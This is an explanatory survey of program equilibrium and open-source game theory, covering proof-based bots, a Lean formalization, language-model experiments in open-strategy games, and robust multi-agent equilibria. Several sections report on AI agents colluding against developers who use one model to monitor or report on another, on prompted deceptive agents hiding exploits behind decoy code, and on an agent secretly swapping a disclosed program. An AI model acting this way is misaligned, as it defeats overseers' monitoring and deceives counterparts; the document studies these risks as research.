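This doesn't make the pair an equilibrium for every ε up to one half, because the player can also submit a program that chooses at random. If ε is one half and the player's program tosses a coin, the simulating program cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The coin-tosser gets 3 with probability 0.375, 5 with probability 0.375, 0 with probability 0.125 and 1 with probability 0.125. Its average is 3.125, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Random programs stop being profitable only when ε is one third or less. A small ε is therefore safer, but it takes more computation.

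The table compares the four programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are the versions with unlimited proof searches.

| Program | Against a rewritten version of itself | Payoff against CooperateBot | Payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | Cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | 5 | 1 |
| Simulating program | Cooperates | 3 | 1 − ε |

The simulating program can lose a little to a defector, but it needs no proofs. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that it also cooperates with proof-based programs. The code implies that if FairBot cooperates, the simulating program will too. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would in turn make the simulating program cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot must be adjusted slightly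 to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Two designers could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other and their programs could still cooperate, although neither program would cooperate with CliqueBot.

### Good and bad equilibria

Program games have many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", named after similar results for repeated games. It states that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of strategies in the ordinary game, possibly random ones, produces those payoffs and each player gets at least as much as the opponent can hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1.

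Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 4. This is an equilibrium if each player submits a program that plays its part when the opponent's code exactly matches the expected code and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, so even Row has no reason to deviate. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing programs when the other submits DefectBot.

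Transparency therefore makes good outcomes possible without ruling out bad ones. The theorem also doesn't cover how players would settle on one equilibrium. If Row and Column each submit the program for the division they prefer, the programs don't match and both players get 1. Cooper and colleagues call the equilibria used to prove the theorem very brittle. Barasz and colleagues left open how programs like theirs would handle bargaining, for example when three players must agree how to divide a prize.

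In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton extended program equilibrium to players who may have private information that isn't in their code, using programs that can decide whether to disclose it. They also found a way to ensure that programs that simulate each other stop running when there are more than two players.

### Checking the theory by machine

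Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory of length-limited proof searches in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Readers don't have to trust those agents, since Lean rejects invalid proofs, but they still have to check that ten basic definitions mean what the researchers intended.

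About 96,000 of the lines support a single step. Critch had assumed that a formal system can verify one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the second proof's length may grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the first's, and showed that this is enough for DupocBot to cooperate with itself.

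They also corrected a mistake by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who had described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect" and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The program actually defects against every opponent once its length limit is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true. The statement therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, whatever the opponent does.

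Another result settles what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, a question Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, while DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. Their formal system treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

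If DupocBot cooperates with CupodBot, then swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout shows that CupodBot defects against DupocBot. Likewise, if DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, so the two always make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must defect and get 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every length limit, though Duclaux and colleagues proved it only for their own formal system.

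By the same swap, two CupodBots defect when k is large, because two DupocBots cooperate. CupodBot therefore defects against its own copy even though it cooperates by default, while DupocBot, which defects by default, cooperates with its own. A designer who chose between them by how friendly their rules sound would choose the wrong one. Löb's theorem favours whichever move a proof triggers, which is defection for CupodBot and cooperation for DupocBot.

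Some pairings remain undecided. Suppose a program cooperates only because its search for a proof, limited to length k, has failed. An opponent with the same limit can rely on this cooperation only if it can prove that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than k. Whether it fits within k depends on an open question about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency have to be. Among 12 programs, Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings and reduced the other nine to questions of this type. PrudentBot has the same difficulty once its searches have a length limit, because it has to prove that an opponent's search fails, so it is unknown whether a limited PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot or with itself.

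Nobody has run these programs against each other, because the proof searches would take far too much computation. Researchers instead proved what each program would do. Most of the results hold only for "sufficiently large" search limits, and the proofs don't establish how large the limits must be.

### Programs that see only part of each other

Real agents rarely see each other's full code. A company may let others query its model without letting them inspect it, or an agent may know only that its opponent comes from the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be running. A "transparency map", which a designer might control, determines which belief each program receives, given the program its opponent submits.

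Each program then needs a rule for acting on its beliefs. The modified DupocBot adds up the probabilities of all the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called caution. Suppose it believes that the opponent is DupocBot with probability 60%, CooperateBot with probability 30% and DefectBot with probability 10%. The total is 90%, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 but not if α is 0.95. It can now lose to a defector, because it may cooperate when the opponent is DefectBot.

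If programs learn nothing about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same can be true even when programs learn a lot. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither chooses its program at random have exactly the same outcomes as the corresponding Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

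To see why, suppose two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one player replaces its program with a look-alike that defects. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium. The same reasoning excludes every outcome in which a player would gain by changing its move alone, so only mutual defection is left.

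The information that a program reveals is therefore useful to its opponent only if it is tied to what the program will do. Even long, accurate documentation is useless if it would fit a defector equally well. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing. If others see only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, its owner can make it behave differently on all other inputs. Tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from real use.

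### How much transparency cooperation takes

Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues relied on computation. They used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The equilibria found with full transparency fall into three groups. In one group the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. Both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them.

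The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies the opponent's treatment of CooperateBot. These three earn the same when they meet one another, but DupocBot is the only one that no newcomer from the eight programs can out-earn.

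The result depends slightly on which programs take part. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one. One troll defects only against DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot. With both trolls present, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

With partial transparency, each belief gave more weight to programs similar to the opponent's real one. Programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against the same opponents in one set of simulations, and if their code had a similar structure in the other. Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.5 supplies 1.5 bits.

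| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, similar behaviour | Transparency needed, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle without settling and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

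Duclaux and colleagues conclude that more transparency leads to more cooperation, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. Two of the pairings among the eight programs depend on the open question about proof lengths. The thresholds above are for the case where the relevant proofs don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but cautious programs can also cooperate at low transparency, stop as transparency rises, and then start again. The researchers don't claim a single threshold in that case, and they leave open whether more transparency favours cooperation in general.

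Each belief is a fixed function of the opponent's program, so a program with access to the function could often work backwards from the belief and identify the opponent exactly. None of the eight programs does this. The transparency thresholds therefore depend on how these simple programs use their information, and a more capable agent might need much less transparency to cooperate.

### A disclosed program that can still change

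Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as one of the most artificial parts of their model. It is also one of the hardest to achieve for an agent that can modify itself. Suppose such an agent discloses FairBot, then replaces it with DefectBot after the opponent has read it. If the opponent doesn't notice, the agent gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Disclosing a program therefore commits an agent to it only if the agent can't secretly change it afterwards.

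Suppose the opponent fails to notice a switch in time with probability s, and defects if it does notice. An agent that switches then expects a payoff of 5s + 1 × (1 − s), or 1 + 4s. The calculation is the same as for DefectBot against the simulating program, so the agent does better by switching if it has a better than even chance of hiding the switch. An opponent that knows this won't cooperate in the first place. If both the agent and the opponent can always hide a switch, the result is again mutual defection.

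Goal stability doesn't solve this problem. The agent that switches keeps its utility function and changes only its policy, because the new policy serves its goals better. An opponent needs assurance about the policy. An agent could provide that by making its policy part of its goals, like the AI in the last section that visibly gave itself a dislike of breaking promises. But then the opponent has to be sure that the agent can't secretly change its goals.

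An agent can still improve its code under such an arrangement. FairBot-like opponents respond only to what they can prove about the agent's behaviour, so an upgrade that preserves the proof is harmless. If the disclosed program includes its own rules for self-modification, opponents can take later versions into account. They would then have to prove that every permitted successor cooperates, which brings back the difficulties with verifying successors. It would be simpler to let opponents inspect the code again at each decision, as long as they can confirm that this code is actually running.

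The need for assurance also conflicts with an owner's ability to correct an agent. An owner who can quietly update an agent can make it defect after others have read its code, and they would not be able to detect the change. Designers could make updates visible to the other parties, but some corrections are urgent or confidential. An agent that its owner can easily correct may therefore be a less credible partner, unless the others also trust the owner.

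### Whom transparency helps

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents the FairBot theorem as a hopeful result. Programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't, so they may cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts defection. This would be useful if AI agents represented rival companies or governments that all wanted to avoid a damaging conflict. Omohundro's plan for peace among self-improving systems relies on agents revealing their code for the same reason.

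Duclaux and colleagues warn that the same mathematics applies to collusion between AI agents. Developers often rely on one AI to check another, for example by having two models debate or by assigning one to report the other's misbehaviour. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both would prefer that neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against the developers. DupocBot's strengths then become a problem, because it resists defectors, cooperates with differently written programs and, in the simulations, survives in every population. The researchers cite the Hugging Face incident, discussed in a later section, as one reason to study how AI agents come to work together.

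The two readings describe the same effect of transparency but differ over whether the people affected want the agents to cooperate. A designer who wants honest reports should therefore limit what the agents can learn about each other, while one who wants a treaty to hold should expand it. Developers could still inspect both agents closely without sharing what they find with the agents, although an agent that obtained the inspection tools could use them on its opponent.

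Limiting what agents know may be difficult when they are copies of the same model. Each copy can learn a lot about the other by examining itself, even if the developers block every message between them. In the simulations where beliefs depended on code similarity, programs with a caution of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.07 (about a fifth of a bit) to cooperate. Using models from different developers to check each other should reduce this shared knowledge. This wouldn't be enough if the agents could query each other, since beliefs based only on behaviour also supported full cooperation.

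## Language models playing games with visible strategies

Programmers had tried program games before anyone gave them to language models. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A second tournament, in 2014, gave programs a built-in, sandboxed way to simulate an opponent.

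A language model can read a program without proving anything about it or running it. It can also write a new program after seeing how the last one performed, so researchers can now watch agents revise their strategies in response to each other.

### Reading an opponent's program

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They asked 12 models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

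The test asks a fairly easy question. A program that cooperates with a harmless opponent may still contain code to exploit a particular one, and the test doesn't show whether a model would notice such code.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

In the main experiment, the open-weight model Kimi-K2 played both sides. Each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The two programs played a game for ten rounds, after which both agents could rewrite their programs. A run had ten such stages, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs. Before rewriting, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs also received each other's current code during play.

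Every agent had instructions to maximise its final score, but the instructions differed in what else they asked for:

- Payoff-maximising agents were only to be efficient and defend their score.
- Cooperative agents were not to manipulate, deceive or harm the opponent, though they could defend themselves.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever that helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

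One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. In the other, the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If the players collect two coins of each colour between them, each scores 2 when both take only their own colour and 0 when both take one of each.

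In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complicated until the last stage. In both games, programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage, when the agents had no earlier program or results to study. After that, the agents did most of the analysis between stages, and their programs inspected code much less and relied on the history of moves. The agents still responded to each other, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before.

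This weakens the link with program equilibrium, in which a player who submits a different program immediately changes the opponent's move. A tit-for-tat program that doesn't read code reacts only after it has lost a round. The agents knew each match had ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each, but a player who switched to a program that defects only in the last round would earn 32. Two plain tit-for-tat programs are therefore close to an equilibrium but not in one, and repetition probably did more than transparency to sustain cooperation.

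In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested a less fragile version of CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, then paired programs that the model had written independently and had each pair play 20 rounds. Across ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. However, the researchers' instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs may have cooperated without detecting any similarity.

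### What the deceptive agents gained

Deceptive agents attempted exploitation more often than the others and were the only ones that regularly used feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead. They and the payoff-maximisers took a moderate number of points from cooperative agents, but deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The count of feints is uncertain because the judge could read each agent's written plan. The judge might have counted a program as a feint because the agent intended to mislead, even if its code would not have misled anyone.

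One published program suggests why deception achieved so little. In the ninth stage of a Coin Game run, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move, choose the best reply, and hide the prediction behind a harmless-looking decoy function. The finished program includes the prediction but not the decoy. It also appears to confuse the two coins, so it predicts that the opponent will chase the wrong one. A more capable model might make neither mistake, so the result is weak evidence that transparency protects cooperative agents from deception.

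### Which instructions spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which instructions that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over from every mixed starting population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Cooperative and deceptive agents may not behave very differently in that game, since most agents ended up playing something like tit for tat.

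Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these end states approximate program equilibria, but they didn't measure how much a player could gain by submitting a different program. The simulation compares only three sets of instructions, using average payoffs from earlier matches. A fourth type of agent might disrupt a population that looks stable in the simulation.

The agents' objectives are also less settled than the preferences in the theory. A few sentences in a prompt turned the same model from a cooperative agent into a deceptive one. Agents could rewrite their programs but not their instructions, so the experiment measures how well Kimi-K2 carries out an assigned objective, not whether an agent would keep a cooperative objective if allowed to change it.

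### Rewriting that doesn't settle down

Agents that keep adjusting to each other can be unstable even when they have the same goal. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had two agents based on o4-mini take turns rewriting their programs. On its turn, each agent read the other's fixed program and tried to write the best reply, using error messages and scores from test games to improve its attempts.

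Lin and colleagues' agents quickly reached the best outcome in three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one of these games, each player gets 11 if both choose their first action and 7 if both choose their second. If only one player switches from the second action to the first, both get −30, so two agents that only ever make the best reply to each other would stay at 7. Lin and colleagues' agents reached 11 almost at once, probably because they could see the whole table of payoffs and aimed for the best cell from the start.

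The agents did worse at foraging, a grid game in which both must stand next to an item of food and load it together. Some individual games came close to the best possible score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later steps. Lin and colleagues' method keeps the best pair of programs it finds, here the pair from step 16, so its final output doesn't reflect the later decline. Deployed agents that kept rewriting themselves would lack this protection unless someone saved earlier versions and could restore them. Because the agents shared every reward, neither had a reason to deceive the other, so the experiment can't show how the method would perform against an agent that exploits its partner.

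### Strategies written in plain English

If a language model reads the opponent's program and acts on a summary of it, the program itself may be unnecessary. Glass therefore replaces it with a short document in ordinary English, which each player submits in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player, the recipient, or keeps them all. The decision can depend on what the recipient's document says the recipient would do as dictator. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and applies the dictator's.

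Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. The utility of receiving v units is ln(1 + v), so extra units matter less to a player who already has many. Keeping all 60 units gives a utility of 4.11, and receiving 30 gives 3.43. Sharing half therefore lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

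| Strategy | Rule | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous to defectors | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other as it would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
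| Selfish | Never share | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The counts include each strategy's decision about its own copy. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. The top three all share conditionally, and every other strategy in the tournament does worse than each of them against at least one opponent.

The coalition and Chivalry both punish Selfish, but they also take from each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards defectors, and Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from Generous. When Glass simulated strong selection for higher scores, this conflict produced two stable populations. About 80% of random starting populations ended up split equally among Mirror, the coalition and a similar conditional cooperator, with almost no Generous players left. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and Generous players made up about 17% of the population. Total welfare was almost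 the same in both, so the coalition and Chivalry lose utility by fighting over how to treat Generous, which hardly affects total welfare.

Whether agents cooperate depends partly on the judge. When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule, "share if the other would share with me", is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. FairBot's designers could use Löb's theorem to prove that two copies of it cooperate. Claude, the judge here, chose sharing because it associated Mirror with tit for tat and other cooperative strategies. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the choice isn't peculiar to one model, though all three may have learned it from similar texts.

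If utility rose in proportion to the number of units, sharing would only move value from one player to the other, so mutual sharing would be no better than mutual taking. Even with Glass's payoffs, a population of only Selfish players is a Nash equilibrium, because no newcomer earns more against them.

The design makes deception almost impossible, because the judge carries out what the document says and a player can't publish one strategy and follow another. A player could still try to write a document that the judge misreads, but none of the nine does. The strategies also never change. A player who knew all nine could write a tenth to exploit them, and Glass accepts that his ranking holds only for the strategies he tested.

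### Changing the rules of the game

Designers can also support cooperation without making strategies visible. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this. Six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which players have similar reasons not to cooperate.

The two most successful methods are contracts and mediation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used to test them, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract can require a lone defector to transfer 2 to the other player. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule to choose moves for players who delegate to it. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect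 for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. This resembles a program equilibrium, except that the players need to read only the mediator's rule, not each other's code.

The other methods rely on past behaviour. Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

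In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection has made higher-earning models more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate it for reputation.

| Method | Average score, all six models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | n/a |
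| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | n/a |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each method except the simpler version of reputation can sustain full cooperation in a similar kind of equilibrium, so the differences in cooperation come from how the models play. The models had the most trouble with reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although a bad reputation then matters less. The fuller version of reputation, which gave them more history, didn't help and may have hurt, though the difference between the two versions is small compared with the variation across games.

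### Does better reasoning lead to defection?

Glass cites the benchmark for the finding that stronger reasoners defect more readily in a single round, but that finding comes from earlier studies that Tewolde and colleagues mention. In their own experiments, the recent models almost always defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated often, about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

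Every model was prompted to maximise its own points, which in these games means defecting. The results therefore show that recent models follow this instruction competently, but not what they would do for a user who also cared about the other side.

Glass suggests that the kind of reasoning that leads an agent to defect against an unknown opponent leads it to cooperate conditionally when it can read the opponent's strategy. This is plausible, but his tournament doesn't test it, because the language models only interpreted documents that somebody else had written and never chose a strategy themselves. A direct test would have the same models play the same single-round game with and without access to each other's strategies.

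### Exploitation under contracts and mediators

Better rules did not protect every player equally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. The problem usually disappeared after selection, because the models that occasionally defected became rare, but a company's agent could still lose money in the meantime.

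Under repetition and reputation, models could respond to earlier moves. Under the other two methods, they proposed contracts or mediators, voted on them and then played once. Selection changed only how common each of the six models was. No model was trained to find weaknesses in the rules or instructed to deceive. The experimenters enforced every contract automatically and ensured that mediators followed their published rules. A real market would need its own way of doing both.

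Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking applies only to these versions of the four methods. A reputation system with an agreed standard for judging past behaviour might do much better. He and his colleagues are still studying deceptive opponents and whether the same methods would help agents collude against third parties.

In a follow-up experiment, models generally cooperated more when told that their opponent made similar decisions to their own. It made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful comparison or was arbitrary, and models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A deceptive agent that could inflate its reported score might therefore win cooperation from models it intended to exploit.

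## Groups of agents with coalitions and corrupted members

A Nash equilibrium guarantees that no player gains by deviating alone. In a large group, several members may deviate together. Others may act in ways that can't be predicted from their payoffs in the game, because they are faulty, are controlled by an attacker, or want something nobody expected. In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern defined a stronger kind of equilibrium that covers both problems. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) explains it with two small games.

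### Resilience and immunity

In the first game, each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each player gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

Suppose ten players all choose 0 and get 1 each. A player who switches alone gets 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two players switch together, they get 2 each and the other eight get 0, which lowers the group's total from 10 to 4.

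An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players gains by deviating. The equilibrium in this game is 1-resilient, as every Nash equilibrium is, but not 2-resilient. For collective stability, an equilibrium must be resilient to coalitions of every size and produce an outcome that the designers wanted.

In the second game, the agents are bargaining. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, since each of its members would get 1 instead of 2. Staying is therefore as resilient as an equilibrium can be, and it gives everyone the highest possible payoff. But if even one agent leaves, for whatever reason, everyone who stayed gets 0.

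Resilience concerns only what deviators gain, so it doesn't cover this danger. An equilibrium is t-immune if the players who stick to the plan are no worse off when up to t others deviate. Staying at the table isn't 1-immune, because a single deviator can leave the players who stay worse off.

This weakness gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each agent thinks every other agent has an independent 1% chance of leaving, perhaps because of a crash. In a group of ten, the other nine all stay 91% of the time, so staying is worth about 1.83. In a group of a hundred, the other 99 all stay only 37% of the time, so staying is worth 0.74. Leaving is always worth 1, so it is the better choice in groups of 70 or more. A plan that isn't immune can therefore stop being an equilibrium once the agents allow for accidents.

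The same game has a much safer equilibrium in which everybody leaves. Each agent then gets 1 whatever the others do, and no coalition smaller than the whole group gains by staying instead. But each agent gets only half of what it would get if everyone stayed.

Abraham and his co-authors call an equilibrium (k,t)-robust if it is both k-resilient and t-immune. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. The t unpredictable members need not be malicious. For example, users of file-sharing networks such as Gnutella gained nothing by sharing their own files, and sharing took bandwidth and risked a lawsuit. Nearly 70% of users shared nothing, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that these hosts may have enjoyed providing music to everyone else.

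This way of counting suits self-modifying agents because t includes both agents whose goals have changed after a bad upgrade and agents that an attacker has taken over. Designers have to predict only how many such agents there might be, not what goals they will have.

### Why robust equilibria are scarce

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium, if players may choose at random. An equilibrium that resists larger coalitions, or that has any level of immunity, may not exist. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has no 2-resilient equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players gain by abandoning it together.

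Immunity can be impossible even when no agent is tempted to do harm. Suppose two robots share a charging station, and each one that maintains it adds 1 to both robots' payoffs. Each robot will maintain the station whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to maintain it, which gives each a payoff of 2. If one robot breaks down, the other's payoff drops to 1. The equilibrium isn't immune because each robot benefits from the other's work, and that benefit is also their reason for sharing a station.

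Engineers usually deal with breakdowns by adding spare capacity, but that can remove the incentive to contribute. Suppose three robots each get a payoff of 2 as long as at least two of them maintain their station, and doing maintenance lowers a robot's payoff by 0.1. If all three maintain it, one can fail without harming the others, but each robot gets 1.9 and could get 2 by stopping while the other two continue. If exactly two maintain it, neither gains by stopping, but a single failure shuts the station. The only plan that is both an equilibrium and immune to one failure is for no robot to do maintenance. Every robot then gets 0, and one failure can't make the others worse off.

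Designers could solve this by rewarding the spare robot or penalising it for idleness. Someone would then have to check who did the work, and the robots would have to trust the checker.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Some games have robust equilibria if the players can use a mediator, a trusted third party that collects information and passes on instructions. Halpern's example is a computer science problem called Byzantine agreement. A general chooses whether his soldiers should attack or retreat, but up to t of the group, possibly including the general, are traitors. All the loyal soldiers must make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow his choice. This is easy with a mediator, because the general can tell the mediator his choice and the mediator can tell everyone else.

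Without a mediator, three people can't solve the problem if one may be a traitor. Suppose soldier A hears "attack" from the general, but soldier B tells A that the general ordered a retreat. Either B is lying or the general gave them different orders, and A can't tell which. If B is lying, the general is loyal and A must attack. Since A sees the same messages in both cases, A must also attack when the general is the traitor. But in that case B, who did hear "retreat", reasons the same way and retreats, so the two loyal soldiers do different things. Longer discussions don't help. In general, agreement is impossible if a third or more of the group may be traitors and members can communicate only by private messages.

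Digital signatures would help, because B couldn't forge an order from the general. If the general had signed conflicting orders, A and B could show them to each other, recognise him as the traitor and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) shows how large a group must be to replace any mediator with "cheap talk", or non-binding messages, while reproducing the mediator's results and staying robust against k colluding members and t unpredictable ones. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to messages that can take any length of time to arrive. The table shows the main results, with an example of two colluders and one unpredictable member.

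| What the members can use | Group size must exceed | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages with unpredictable delays | 4k + 4t | 13 |
| Private messages that arrive on time | 3k + 3t | 10 |
| The same, with known utilities and a punishment strategy | 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Broadcasts that everyone receives identically | 2k + 2t | 7 |
| Cryptography | k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted register of signing keys | k + t | 4 |

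In the last three rows, a member may still gain a little by deviating, but the group can make that gain as small as it likes. If message delays are unpredictable, accepting a similar small error reduces the requirement from 4k + 4t to 3k + 3t.

A punishment strategy is a plan that leaves every player worse off than the equilibrium would, even if up to k + t players refuse to take part. The players threaten to use it if they catch someone cheating. With a punishment strategy, six players can replace a mediator despite one self-interested deviator and one malicious member, but five players can't always do so, even approximately.

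Relying on punishment also makes it harder to limit the number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues prove that no procedure with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every three-player game, because the punishment stops being effective at some point before the end. Players defect in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for a similar reason, since no later round remains in which to punish them.

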